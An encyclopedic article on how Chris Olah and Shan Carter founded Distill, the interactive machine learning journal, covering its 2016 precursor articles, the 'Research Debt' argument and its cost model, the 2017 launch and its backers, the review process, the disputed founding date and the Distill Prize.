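# The founding of Distill, the interactive machine learning journal, by Chris Olah and Shan Carter

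## The interactive articles that came before the journal

Distill was an online journal of clear, often interactive articles about machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Chris Olah and Shan Carter, who then worked at Google Brain, a Google research group, announced it on 20 March 2017. Its site, distill.pub, already had four articles from 2016. After five years, its editors announced a break.

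Around 2016, machine learning researchers published mainly at selective conferences rather than in journals. Computer science conferences typically accept between 10% and 30% of submissions, and a rejected paper had to wait months for the next deadline. Many researchers therefore also posted their papers on arXiv, a public server where papers can appear before peer review. Sutton and Gong (2017) searched arXiv for papers from 63 leading computer science conferences and found over 60% of the machine learning papers, compared with 23% for computer science as a whole. At ICML, a leading machine learning conference, 204 of the 427 papers accepted in 2017 were online before the reviewers' decisions came out. Sutton and Gong thought that by then nobody could keep up with deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) without following arXiv closely.

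The papers that circulated this fast were PDFs, with text, equations and a few figures laid out for print. Readers who wanted a gentler explanation usually had to hope that somebody had written one on a personal blog.

An interactive article is a web page that explains a result with diagrams or running models that the reader can change. The best-known case for this kind of writing came from outside machine learning. In *Explorable Explanations*, Victor (2011) used the title phrase for explanatory text whose examples the reader can manipulate. One of his examples is a digital audio filter with two settings, cutoff frequency and resonance. A textbook would print the equations and perhaps two response curves. Victor made the settings draggable, so a reader can also discover that the filter can become unstable at low resonance and that the formula for the cutoff frequency is only an approximation,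 which is good at high resonance and worse elsewhere.

Victor complained that most interactive widgets drop people in a sandbox and leave them to work it out, which he did not count as explanation. He wanted the author to guide the reader, and the text to work even for someone who never uses the interactive parts. The second condition matters in practice, since The New York Times later said that only a fraction of its readers interact with such graphics at all. In a 2024 postscript, Victor recommended Distill but added that almost all the articles now called explorable explanations are lessons. He had meant the term for arguments, with models that a sceptical reader could alter to rebut the author.

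### The founders' earlier work

Before Distill, Olah explained deep learning on his blog, colah.github.io, which had drawn more than two million reads by March 2017. Most of its articles took between 50 and 200 hours to write. *Visualizing MNIST* (2014), named after a standard collection of handwritten digits, addresses the difficulty that people reason easily about two or three dimensions while machine learning works with thousands. *Visualizing Representations* includes a map of words in which cities, foods and body parts each have their own region, followed by an interactive version. *GAN Lab* (2018), a paper about an interactive teaching tool, credits Olah's essays and Andrej Karpathy's browser demos with inspiring many later visualizations for novices. Olah stopped writing deep learning articles for the blog the day Distill launched, partly because a personal blog gives its owner most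 of the credit.

Carter came from news graphics. In 2012 he did much of the development of the main visualization in The New York Times's interactive electoral map. *Shan Carter (and an army of others) share some sketches* (chartsnthings, 2012) shows the versions he threw away: a distorted map, a map split into regions, two maps side by side, and a design with no geography. He said there that "mockups are for suckers," and he mostly tried ideas directly in working web code.

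Later that year Carter and his colleague Mike Bostock made "512 Paths to the White House". Nine battleground states could each go to either candidate, which gives 2⁹ = 512 outcomes, far too many to list usefully. In OpenNews' *The NYT's Visual Election Outcome Explorer*, Bostock explains that they had settled on a branching tree early, but the design only came together when Carter thought of ending each branch at the point where the race was decided. Obama won in 431 of the outcomes, Romney won in 76, and five were ties, as Rivas reported in *Obama Has 431 Ways to Win, Romney Has 76 Ways to Win*. Readers could click to give a state to either candidate and see which paths remained. If Florida went to Obama, 75 of Romney's 76 paths disappeared, an example that the data visualization blog FlowingData picked out the day before the election.

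The two lines of work met at Google in TensorFlow Playground, a small neural network that runs in the browser. *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (Smilkov, Carter and colleagues, 2017) lists Olah's essays among the project's inspirations. Users change the number of layers, the learning rate or the training data, press play, and watch the network succeed or fail at separating two sets of points. A small heatmap on each unit shows what it responds to. The Playground resembles the kind of sandbox that Victor disliked, but its web address records each configuration, and Smilkov and colleagues used this to arrange configurations into lessons. Two of Carter's co-authors on the paper, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, later wrote for Distill.

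### From attention to t-SNE

The founders wrote the first article themselves. Olah and Carter (2016), in *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks*, dated 8 September, explain four extensions of the recurrent neural network, a network that works through a sequence, such as a sentence, one item at a time. All four depend on the same trick. Take the Neural Turing Machine, which is a recurrent network with a separate memory. Training improves a network by small adjustments, and there is no small adjustment between reading slot 7 and reading slot 8. So the network reads every slot at once, in different proportions. If slot $i$ holds $M_i$ and the proportions $a_i$ add up to one, the network reads

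$$r = \sum_i a_i M_i .$$

The proportions can change gradually, so the network can learn where to look. Researchers call this set of proportions attention. In the other extensions, a network uses attention to focus on particular words while translating, to set the number of computation steps, or to choose an arithmetic operation by running all of them and averaging the results.

These techniques already existed. The article's contribution was to present them together, in diagrams that share one visual style and add one part at a time, so that readers could see the single idea behind work published in separate papers. Olah and Carter also explain a drawback of the approach, which is that computation grows in proportion to the size of the memory because the network accesses every slot at every step.

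*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* followed on 13 October 2016. Of the four articles, it is the clearest example of a reader learning by changing something. Its lead author, Wattenberg, had also worked in the news business, and his Harvard profile lists some of the earliest pieces of interactive journalism among his work.

t-SNE, which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2008, draws high-dimensional data as a flat map. It first works out, for each point $i$, how strongly every other point $j$ counts as a neighbour, given the distance $d_{ij}$ between them:

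$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-d_{ik}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)} .$$

These shares add up to one. The width $\sigma_i$ determines how far away other points can be and still get a sizeable share. The algorithm sets it separately for each point so that the entropy of the shares, a measure of how spread out they are, equals the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity, a number that the user supplies. If a point's shares were split equally among $k$ neighbours, the entropy would be $\log_2 k$ and the perplexity $k$, so perplexity is roughly a guess at how many close neighbours each point has. The algorithm then moves the points on the plane until their neighbour relations there match the original ones as closely as it can.

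*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) shows t-SNE maps of data with no clusters, 500 points drawn at random from a single round cloud (a Gaussian distribution) in 100 dimensions. At perplexity 2 the map shows dramatic clusters that are not in the data. Even random points have nearest neighbours, and when the algorithm looks at only about two of them per point, it pulls chance neighbours together and pushes everything else away. At perplexity 30 the clumps are gone and the points spread out almost evenly. Wattenberg and colleagues point out that in 100 dimensions the points lie close to the surface of a sphere at roughly equal spacing, although people picture a Gaussian as dense in the middle. The even map is therefore more accurate than a plain projection onto two coordinates.

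Somebody who saw only the perplexity 2 picture could not tell these clumps from real ones. When the reader raises the perplexity, the clumps dissolve although the data is unchanged, which shows that the setting made them. A printed page could show some of this with a row of plots at different perplexities, and the article has such rows too. But its interactive diagrams also run t-SNE in the reader's browser, with a library that Karpathy wrote, so the reader can watch the map form step by step and run it again. Watching the steps matters because maps that are stopped too early have strange pinched shapes. Repeating the run matters because the result can change. For a knotted loop of points, five runs at perplexity 2 gave a circle twice and a broken curve three times, while five runs at perplexity 50 gave the same picture every time.

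The other examples show more ways to misread the map. A cluster ten times as dispersed as another looks about the same size. Another example has three clusters, with one pair five times as far apart as another pair. With 50 points in each cluster, a perplexity of 50 shows these distances well, but with 200 points in each, none of the perplexities the authors tried does. They advise looking at several plots before believing any of them.

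Bergam, Snoeck and Verma later proved a limit to that advice in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025). A map can show crisp clusters when the data barely have any, and no perplexity will reveal the difference. Adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies each exponential in the formula above by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels because it appears on both the top and the bottom of the fraction. A large enough $C$ makes all the points almost equally far from one another, yet the possible maps are exactly the same as before. Bergam and colleagues built such a version of a well-known set of 2,638 single-cell genetic measurements, and its map was practically indistinguishable from the real one. The altered version keeps the order of each point's neighbours, nearest to farthest, and t-SNE does convey something about that order. So a reader of the 2016 article who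 changes the perplexity will catch the false clumps in the random cloud, but cannot find out in the same way how far apart two clusters really are.

### Checkerboards and handwriting

The third article, *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016), also from October 2016, contained new research. Images that neural networks generate often have a faint checkerboard pattern, and the article traces much of it to deconvolution, the step that enlarges a small image. In this step, each point of the small image adds to a square of pixels in the large one. If the squares are three pixels wide and start every two pixels, neighbouring squares overlap on every second pixel, which receives twice as much. In two dimensions this happens along both axes, so some pixels receive four times as much as others.

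In principle a network could learn to compensate, but in practice it rarely does so completely. The remedy, which needs only a few lines of code, is to enlarge the image first by copying the nearest pixels and then apply an ordinary convolution (a small filter that slides over the image). The most telling evidence is a set of images from untrained networks. Their random weights already produced the pattern, and the new method removed it, so training could not have been the only cause. All of the evidence consists of side-by-side pictures. More thorough experiments were to follow in papers from Google Brain, and the technique was given its own article because it cut across several of them.

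Carter, David Ha, Ian Johnson and Olah wrote the last of the four, *Four Experiments in Handwriting with a Neural Network* (2016). The same visualization blog, FlowingData, dates it to December in *Handwriting with a neural network*. Ha had trained a recurrent network with 500 memory cells to produce pen strokes, and made it small enough to run in a browser. The reader writes a few letters and the network continues in a similar hand, mostly producing convincing gibberish. A single continuation reveals little about what the network has learned, because it might be unusually good or bad by chance. So the article shows up to 50 possible continuations at each point, in green where the stroke would have veered right and in orange where it would have veered left. The continuations agree in some places and diverge in others, for instance where the letter could still become an "a" or a "g".

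The second half of the article looks inside the network. A heatmap shows the activity of all 500 cells along the line of writing, and the reader can click on a cell to colour the strokes by its activity. Cell 494 seemed to predict when the pen was about to lift, and others seemed to follow the pen's direction or its position on the page. People picked out these patterns by eye, and the article includes no experiment that switches cell 494 off to see whether the pen lifts go wrong. The article suggests that groups of cells may matter more than single ones, and its final figure sorts the cells with a one-dimensional version of t-SNE to bring out the groups. The similarity measure was chosen because it worked best of the several tried, which is a reason for some caution about the figure's tidy bands. The article already shows an interest in what single parts of a network do, which became the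 subject of a large share of what Distill later published.

### A shared platform in 2016

Olah and Carter were already doing the work of journal editors on the four articles that the journal later collected, for a small group of authors, most of whom had ties to Google. Wattenberg and colleagues thank Olah and Carter "for creating this platform", and Carter for design and editorial help. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah thank Carter for improving their first interactive diagram and for "editorial taste". Olah both edited and co-wrote the handwriting article, and a note at the end describes what each of its four contributors did.

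The articles already had a way to handle mistakes too. Van der Maaten, the co-inventor of t-SNE, pointed out that one plot of two plain clusters in the t-SNE article used a perplexity of 100, more than the number of points, which makes the algorithm behave unexpectedly. The text was corrected on 18 October 2016, five days after publication, with a dated note crediting him. The pages' current DOIs (permanent article identifiers) are weaker evidence of an early journal, since editors can add them afterwards. But by November 2016 a trade magazine, Computer Vision News (2016), had used examples from the t-SNE article and cited it as "Distill, 2016", four months before Olah and Carter announced Distill.

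## Research debt and the case for a journal

On 22 March 2017, two days after the announcement, Olah and Carter published their argument for the new journal in *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017). They compare learning a research field to climbing a mountain. Each new researcher spends years getting to the top, then adds a few stones, which makes the climb longer for the next person. People take the hard climb as a sign of how much the field has achieved, and some treat it as a rite of passage. Olah and Carter call it "a mountain of debt" and think it could be far easier, with good tutorials, reviews and textbooks as the staircases.

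Research debt is their name for the accumulated cost of ideas left badly explained or half digested. They also define it as "the accumulation of missing interpretive labor". Interpretive labor is the effort of making an idea understood, which the explainer and the audience divide between them. The essay's references include a 2015 post by Elizabeth Van Nostrand with that phrase as its title. Olah and Carter list four forms of research debt, and the list also appears in Alignment Forum's *Distillation & Pedagogy*, a wiki page on a site for AI alignment research:

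- Poor exposition: often nobody has written a good explanation of an important idea, so people have to struggle to understand it.
- Undigested ideas: most ideas start out rough, and become much easier once somebody finds the right analogies and language for them.
- Bad abstractions and notation: fields get stuck with their first formalisms. One of the essay's examples is electric charge, where an object with extra electrons counts as negative.
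- Noise: countless papers compete for attention, with no easy way to filter or summarize them.

Olah and Carter think experts mostly experience research debt as noise. Poor exposition makes the noise worse, because readers often want only a one-sentence summary of a paper but have to struggle through the whole paper to get it. Career incentives also make it worse by rewarding researchers for publishing a lot.

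The name "research debt" is modelled on technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts in code that save time at first but cause trouble later. Research software has plenty of technical debt. *The Nature of Technical Debt in Research Software* (2026) draws on 28,680 code comments from nine projects and interviews with 11 practitioners. It adds a category called scientific debt, meaning poor scientific assumptions and inaccuracies in the code that can make the results invalid. Research debt can build up even when the code is clean and the results are right. A theorem with a terrible proof is still true, but others will have trouble understanding it and building on it.

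Research debt also goes beyond bad writing, since a paper can have clear sentences and still use muddled concepts. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) give the example of "deconvolution", a term in the title of Distill's third article. It properly means reversing a convolution, but deep learning researchers began to use it for a different operation, the image-enlarging step that produces the checkerboard patterns discussed in that article. Copy-editing cannot fix this, because readers who meet the word in a new paper still have to work out which operation the author means.

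Olah and Carter compare young ideas to early prototypes in engineering. They consider a stage of research debt natural and don't blame anybody for publishing a rough idea, but they object that researchers put the rough version in a paper and then abandon it. Sometimes a few people have a much better version in their heads but never share it because it isn't the kind of thing they could traditionally publish.

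### The cost of understanding

The essay has a small model of this. Suppose that one person explains an idea to $N$ readers. If explaining it takes $a$ hours and each reader needs $b$ hours to understand it, the total cost is

$$a + bN .$$

The explainer puts in effort $a$ once, however many readers there are, while every reader puts in effort $b$. With a large audience, even a tiny reduction in $b$ saves a lot of effort overall. Olah's average blog post had over 100,000 readers, so saving each one a second would save about 28 hours in total (the essay rounds this up to 30).

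Spending $\Delta a$ more hours on an explanation is worthwhile if each of its $N$ readers saves more than $\Delta a / N$ hours. For 100 extra hours and 100,000 readers, that is 3.6 seconds each. But few papers have anything like 100,000 readers, and with 50, each would have to save two hours. The case for distillation is therefore much stronger for an idea that half the field needs, such as attention or t-SNE, than for a typical conference paper.

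In this model, however, the extra writing benefits society, but the author has no incentive to do it because all the benefit goes to the readers.

This remains true when the authors and the readers are the same people. Suppose that each of $N$ researchers writes one explanation and reads everybody else's. Each of them then spends

$$a + b(N-1)$$

hours. If they have $T$ hours available, the largest group in which everyone can keep up with everyone else has

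$$N = 1 + \frac{T - a}{b}$$

members. Take some made-up numbers: with 500 hours a year, 20 hours of writing and 5 hours to read each colleague's work, the limit is 97 people. If everyone doubled their writing time to 40 hours and this halved the reading time, the limit would rise to 185. All of them would benefit from such an agreement. But my colleagues' writing determines how long I spend reading, and my own writing doesn't, so each researcher would still save time by writing carelessly while the others took trouble.

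Olah and Carter argue that when a group outgrows its limit, people protect themselves by specializing, and the field fragments. One sign of how $N$ grows is that monthly arXiv submissions in all fields roughly doubled from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, as Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*.

The model is crude. It assumes that extra hours of writing make the reading easier, and it counts someone who closes the page after ten seconds as a reader. It also treats the number of readers as fixed. A good explanation attracts people who would otherwise have given up, and the formula counts their reading time against the explanation, although reaching them may be its greatest benefit.

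### From research debt to a journal

A cost model doesn't by itself justify a journal. Together with the launch announcement, the essay amounts to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Better explanation saves the field more than it costs.
2. Many researchers want to do this work but lack credit and a career path.
3. They lack credit partly because no venue accepts work that doesn't fit in a PDF.
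4. So a journal for such work would produce more of it.

Olah and Carter support their claim that better explanation is worth the effort with the arithmetic above, but offer no measurements. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026) later analysed 24,772 papers from NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*. Abstracts became harder to read, falling from about 24 in 1987 to about 13 in 2024 on a standard readability scale where higher scores mean easier text. Acronyms in titles became about ten times as common, and roughly 89% of the acronyms in abstracts appeared fewer than ten times, so readers had to learn them for little benefit. The most cited tenth of papers had slightly more readable abstracts than the least cited tenth, by about two points.

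This fits the essay's account of poor exposition and noise, but it is weak evidence that distillation is worthwhile. The most and least cited papers differ only slightly in readability, and the link may have other causes. Readability formulas rely on features such as word and sentence length, so they can't detect undigested ideas. When Rangarajan and Krishnan had six language models rate the same abstracts, the ratings stayed about level until 2022 and then improved.

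Another argument is that the field does better by rushing. Several readers of drafts of *Troubling Trends* pointed out to Lipton and Steinhardt that a common training method for neural networks takes fast, noisy steps and usually reaches a solution sooner than the careful version. Research might work the same way. The breakthrough paper on recognizing images with deep networks combined several techniques without testing each one separately. Some turned out to be unnecessary, but the tests may not have been worth the delay for everyone else. Lipton and Steinhardt accept that this argument has some force, but doubt that the field has found the best balance between speed and quality. They also mention that the people who have new ideas need not be the ones who carefully collect and distil them.

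Olah and Carter call the work of refining and explaining existing ideas "research distillation", and they want the research distiller to be as recognized a role as the theoretician or the experimentalist. They don't think a field can leave this work to one textbook author, who would have too little energy to polish every idea from scratch, or to writers without research expertise. Explaining an idea well often changes the idea itself, and they say it can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery.

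*Research Debt* states flatly that lots of people want to distill research but lack a career path, places to learn, examples and role models. The founders based this on their own experience and conversations with colleagues. They did no survey, and people who talk to a well-known explainer about explaining are not a random sample of researchers.

Keer (2017), who had left academic physics after a thesis with the standard line "I love physics but I'm bad at research", recognized the description. In *Research debt, double distilled*, Keer calls research distillation a "reasonably close fit" for what Keer had wanted to do. Keer thinks that distillers keep going over the same ground because they want to understand it, and that they soon disappear from a system that rewards only new results. This is one person's account, and Keer cheerfully admits that the enthusiasm is mostly self-interest, but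 Keer comes from outside machine learning and the founders' circle. Keer is also more optimistic than Olah and Carter about the effort required, and thinks that anybody with half-decent notes on a badly explained topic can help by putting them online.

A more cynical explanation for the shortage is that researchers benefit from making their work seem difficult. In the essay, Olah and Carter agree that such incentives exist, especially for people whose work is uninteresting or hard to reproduce, or who want to keep competitors from catching up. In their experience, though, most good researchers don't seem to care much about this. They say the main problem is that taking time away from getting new results isn't worth researchers' while. They concede that they may not be cynical enough, or that other fields may be different.

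This account leaves out the influence of reviewers. When Lipton was a PhD student, an experienced colleague told him that a paper needed more equations, because equations tend to convince reviewers of a paper's technical depth even when they are hard to decipher. Lipton and Steinhardt call mathematics that impresses without clarifying "mathiness", and Steinhardt admits to an example in his own work. Even an author who doesn't want to seem difficult may write this way to get a paper accepted. If this is common, a journal with different reviewers could reward clarity in its own articles, but the conferences would keep producing research debt.

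In their announcement of *Distill*, Carter and Olah (2017) say that machine learning has plenty of conferences and journals but none dedicated to this kind of work. The existing venues have other priorities, and most can't publish an interactive diagram. Without a dedicated venue, they argue, many significant contributions don't count as "real academic contributions", and the people who make them miss out on the support that academics normally get.

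Distill's overview page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, describes how authors whose work won't fit in a PDF also write a "proxy paper", a conventional paper that exists to get them credit. This gives them more work and splits the audience's attention between two versions. TensorFlow Playground looks like an example, since anybody could open the tool in a browser but Carter and his colleagues also wrote a conventional paper about it.

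An online journal clearly removes the technical obstacle. It is less clear that the lack of a venue held distillation back, because a good static survey or tutorial fits in a PDF. By 2018 *Foundations and Trends in Machine Learning*, a series of long surveys, was publishing such work, and Lipton and Steinhardt still thought there were too few strong papers of this kind.

For a journal to produce more distillation, the people who hire and fund researchers must also take its articles seriously, and the credit must be worth more to an author than the new results they could have produced in the same time. A journal adds a reward for writing but doesn't reduce the effort it takes, $a$. Olah and Carter knew that a journal would not be enough, so they also planned a cash prize and free tools to make the articles easier to build. They wrote that a complete ecosystem would also need places to learn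 the skills and reliable jobs.

In Distill (2018), an update on the journal's progress, the editors counted 12 papers and described a relatively small pool of potential authors. Perhaps fewer people wanted to do the work than the founders had believed, or many wanted to but few could. The editors eventually settled on the second explanation, and in Distill (2021) they gave up the belief that a journal would bring credit and more articles.

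### Olah's reasons and the safety motive

The idea of research debt began as Olah's answer to a worry about his own career. He thought his main contribution was that he could both draw and understand machine learning. He had done some useful research, but he was best at explaining other people's discoveries, and he found it hard not to see this as secondary in a field called research. About a year before Distill's launch, the worry became acute, and his work often felt illegitimate to him. Then he talked to other people who explained research and found that some of them felt the same pressure to do something else.

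This makes Olah a good witness to the insecurity the essay describes, but a less typical example of the lack of support. *Research Debt* acknowledges that he benefited a great deal from informal help. He thought that excellent distillers could get very good jobs, but that outsiders couldn't see how, which made trying a big gamble.

He had two other reasons for starting a journal, neither of which depended on whether hiring committees would respect it. One was to make collaboration easier, since co-authors get little credit on somebody else's blog and people who work elsewhere can't publish on a company's blog. Distill would be a neutral place to publish, and would list authors and their affiliations at the top of the page, as an ordinary paper does.

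The other was to get some distance from his own blog. Its success had set such a high standard that even a passing thought took a huge amount of energy to post. He also had strong views on subjects like animal welfare, and felt it would be an abuse to air them to an audience that had come for deep learning. With his serious technical writing somewhere else, he could use the blog for personal interests again.

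Distill's overview page also gives a motive that has little to do with careers. According to the page, machine learning will change how people and computers interact, so its techniques should be transparent enough that people can "understand and safely control how they work." The example given is the handwriting model, whose internal activity readers can watch as it writes.

Research debt arises when somebody understands an idea, or could with some more thought, but the public explanation falls short. A trained neural network poses a different problem, because there may be nobody who understands it yet, and somebody has to do the research before there is anything to distil. The overview page doesn't explain how seeing inside a model would lead to controlling it, and the handwriting article covered only patterns that its authors could pick out by eye.

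### Later uses of the term

The vocabulary spread further than the journal did, and "distillation" took on a broader meaning. In an August 2020 version of the Alignment Forum wiki, it means any work that makes a complicated subject easier to follow. For Olah and Carter, the distiller often has to improve the idea as well. The posts filed under the wiki heading include summaries, reading lists and a "Call For Distillers".

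In the mathematics thesis *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning*, Crescenzi (2024) credits Olah and Carter with the phrase "research debt" and warns that this debt is increasing. Crescenzi counts unproven conjectures as part of it, alongside bad notation and unclear explanations. This stretches the term a good deal, since explaining a conjecture clearly does not prove it. Crescenzi also proposes a different remedy, hoping that category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, can give machine learning a common language.

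In April 2025 the Topos Institute published *Distilling Research at Scale* (Oderinwale, 2025), an essay on how to produce more distillations. It uses the 2017 definition word for word and argues that explanation has fallen behind the production of new research. The essay misdates Distill's launch to 2018. It also describes the journal's goal as clarifying existing findings rather than introducing new ones, although the 2016 checkerboard article already contained new research.

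Oderinwale still sees the shortage of incentives that Olah and Carter complained about, with academics too busy for work that doesn't advance their careers. One of the main proposals is for authors to build interactive diagrams as separate parts that other people could cite and embed in their own articles. Somebody who uses t-SNE in a paper could then borrow an existing explanation of it. In the 2017 model, this would lower $a$, the effort of explaining, for everyone after the first author.

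## What was launched on 20 March 2017, and who backed it

Five announcements of Distill came out on 20 March 2017. Carter and Olah wrote Google's, and Olah posted another on his own blog. OpenAI, DeepMind (an AI laboratory with the same parent company as Google) and YC Research (a research group started by the investment firm Y Combinator) each published one.

Carter and Olah begin by claiming that human understanding is part of science. Somebody has to develop the notations, analogies and visualizations that let other people grasp a result, and they object to treating this work as "a minor side project". They then discuss the lack of a venue for it. Olah makes a more personal case on his blog (colah, 2017), where he tells readers that the first Distill articles are substantially better than anything on the blog.

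The most ambitious version came from Michael Nielsen, a fellow at YC Research. On the Y Combinator blog, Nielsen (2017) complained that most academic journals were "stuck in the early 1900s" and wrote that "readers" was no longer a sufficient word for Distill's users. He wanted an article to combine explanation, code, data and visualizations, so that people could change a model, try out a hypothesis and see the result immediately. He hoped researchers might one day do exploratory work inside such an article, though he called this an ideal.

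OpenAI and DeepMind expected less from Distill. In a short OpenAI post, Brockman and Karpathy (2017) welcomed a journal for communicating results well, whether new or old. DeepMind (2017) also stressed clear communication, and placed Distill among the many ways the field already shared its work, including arXiv, surveys, blog posts, podcasts and two journals run by the research community.

The four launch articles fitted this modest description better than Nielsen's. Readers could rerun t-SNE or write along with the handwriting network, but only with the controls the authors had built. Some later articles came closer to his ideal by linking their diagrams to notebooks, pages of code that a reader can edit and run in the browser. In its August 2018 update, Distill reported that over 6,000 readers had opened one, about 3% of those who had viewed the articles with notebooks. Few readers therefore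 went on to experiment, although 6,000 is a large number of people to open a paper's code.

The same update has an example of an author learning from making a diagram. Gabriel Goh wrote an early Distill article about momentum, which speeds up training by carrying part of each step over into the next. According to the editors, Goh saw where his own thinking was incomplete when he built the interactive version. This is some support for Nielsen's hope, though the example is about the diagram's maker rather than its users.

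### The authoring tools

Carter and Olah planned to start with a journal, a prize and tools for making interactive articles. The main tool was a web template. According to Distill's guide for authors, the author loads one script into a web page and marks the byline, citations and appendix with special tags. The references go at the bottom in BibTeX, a format that many researchers already use. The script then formats the page in Distill's style.

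The template saved authors work on layout and citations. They could build the rest however they liked, but they still had to think of a good diagram and program it.

Distill released the template under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to its list of code repositories, so anyone could reuse or modify it without submitting to the journal. David Ha, who co-wrote the handwriting article, later used the template to publish an article on "world models" on a separate site.

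### Registration

Nielsen wrote that Distill was "integrated in standard ways" into scholarly publishing. Most of this integration was paperwork, and its significance is easy to overstate.

| Feature | What it provides | What it does not certify |
|---|---|---|
| ISSN 2476-0757, registered with the Library of Congress | Identifies the periodical in library catalogues | Quality, or independence from an owner |
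| DOIs through Crossref, a registry for scholarly publishers | A permanent identifier and a citation record for each article | That anybody reviewed the article |
| Listing in Google Scholar | Helps people find the articles and counts citations to them | Quality, since Google Scholar also lists preprints and theses |
| Creative Commons Attribution licence | Lets anybody copy or adapt an article if they credit the authors | Accuracy |

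Distill's policy page lists the Library of Congress registration under "Scholarly Recognition". Kent Anderson, a publishing executive, objected to this in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018), because getting an ISSN is a clerical step that thousands of journals and magazines complete. He was right about the ISSN, but the registrations did have a practical use for authors. People could cite a Distill article like any other paper, and Nielsen expected the Google Scholar listing to help authors get academic credit.

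A DOI links to wherever the publisher keeps an article but doesn't preserve it. Distill's *Information for Archivists & Librarians* describes replicated copies of the data, an independent copy at the Internet Archive, and a plan to look into LOCKSS, a system in which libraries store copies of journals. Distill also invited libraries to keep their own copies, which the open licence already allowed.

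### Peer review on GitHub

Distill ran its reviews on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. An author put the article in a repository there, gave the reviewers access and emailed the editors. Under Distill's final policy, the editors took roughly one to four weeks to decide whether a submission looked suitable. If it did, an editor chose outside reviewers, and this stage took another one to three months. The reviewers judged whether the article advanced the field's discussion, how well it communicated, and whether its general claims matched its results.

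Reviewers commented and authors replied in GitHub "issues", the discussion threads programmers use to report bugs. Distill made each article's repository public on publication, so readers could see what the reviewers had objected to and what the author had changed. For Goh's article, they could trace the text back to early drafts. Readers could also open new issues after publication, and if the author didn't answer a serious one, Distill might display it in the article's margin.

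This is more than most journals show their readers. But it covers only successful submissions, because authors could decide whether to share the reviews of unpublished work. To judge how strict Distill was, a reader would also need to see what it rejected.

The public record is also not enough to establish that the editors were impartial, and the journal's original process made impartiality difficult. Most researchers lacked the design skills for a Distill article, so the editors mentored them, sometimes for 20 to 80 hours per article. The same editors then had to decide whether to publish their work. They found these dual roles "paralyzing" and dropped mentoring from the policy in August 2018. Publication of an early article is therefore good evidence that several people worked hard to make it clear and correct, but weaker evidence that an impartial editor approved it.

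Editors could not handle the review of their own articles. They had to find an "acting editor" from the research community who was independent of the authors, which the 2018 update called "a pretty common situation".

According to the policy page, articles published before the first official policy were reviewed only informally. The editors replaced and archived that policy in August 2018, but it probably dates from around the launch. In his announcement, Nielsen directed prospective authors to a page about publishing in Distill, and the editors later described the mentoring as the process they had adopted when they started. If the policy does date from around the launch, the informally reviewed articles are the four from 2016.

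### 2016 or 2017?

Distill's own pages support two founding dates, 2016 and March 2017. Its overview page says that the journal "operated 2016-2021", and its first volume is also from 2016. Distill matched issue numbers to months, so that volume starts with Issue 9, for the September article on attention. Issues 9, 10 and 12 make up the whole volume, and they all appeared before anybody had announced a journal. The launch month is Volume 2, Issue 3.

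The Scholarly Kitchen found it odd that the first paper was older than the announcement. Two months later, the editors explained in a note to their 2018 update that Distill "operated informally for several months before launching itself as a journal." The DOIs of the 2016 articles aren't evidence against this, since it isn't clear when Distill registered them.

Distill is best described as having begun publishing on 8 September 2016 and become a journal on 20 March 2017. Its end date is also slightly unclear. The editors announced the hiatus on 2 July 2021 but exempted papers already under review, and the list of issues runs to September 2021.

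### The steering committee and the supporters

Carter and Olah described the steering committee as leaders from machine learning and user interface design. It had at least six members:

- Michael Nielsen of YC Research
- Andrej Karpathy of OpenAI, who had written the t-SNE library that the second article used
- Shakir Mohamed of DeepMind
- Ian Goodfellow, a machine learning researcher whom the editors thanked in 2018 for helping them find acting editors
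- Mike Bostock, the creator of the visualization library D3 and Carter's former colleague at The New York Times
- Amanda Cox, a data journalist at The New York Times

The last two names come from Packt's *Google Distill* (2017), an article for data professionals that appeared two months after the launch. All six except Bostock and Cox worked for one of the organizations that announced Distill. Carter and Olah ran the journal, and the committee's known work was fairly light. It helped with conflicts of interest, and people could report misconduct to its members instead of the editors.

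The backing was less substantial than the announcements make it sound. Google called Distill a collaboration with OpenAI, DeepMind, YC Research "and others", and Nielsen wrote of "considerable support". OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research publicly endorsed the journal, and each had somebody on the committee. But the only funding mentioned in the five posts was for the prize, not for running the journal. The editors were volunteers who edited it alongside their research jobs.

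Distill's legal status is unclear. Google's post called it "an independent organization". Its publisher was the Distill Working Group, which Distill described as a group of machine learning researchers based mainly in San Francisco. In June 2018 The Scholarly Kitchen reported that it had found no record of Distill or the Working Group as a separate legal entity, and that Google owned the domain. The domain's ownership became part of a wider dispute over the journal's independence.

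### The Distill Prize

The prize was for communicating and refining ideas in machine learning and related subjects. Distill announced on the prize's page that it would give awards of $10,000 each, every year from 2018. The number of winners would depend on how much outstanding work there was. People could nominate others but not themselves, and work published anywhere was eligible.

The initial endowment of $125,000 was enough for 12 awards. It came from Olah, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jeff Dean of Google, DeepMind, and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization. Olah gave $25,000 of his own money, Open Philanthropy gave the same amount, and the other three gave the remaining $75,000. Brockman and Dean were listed as individuals, and DeepMind was the only AI laboratory that gave as an institution.

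The prize was legally separate from the journal, which neither funded nor awarded it. Anderson took it to be an award for the best papers in Distill, and wondered how that could work when so many of the authors were also editors. The eligibility rules remove much of this concern, though the editors did help evaluate the submissions.

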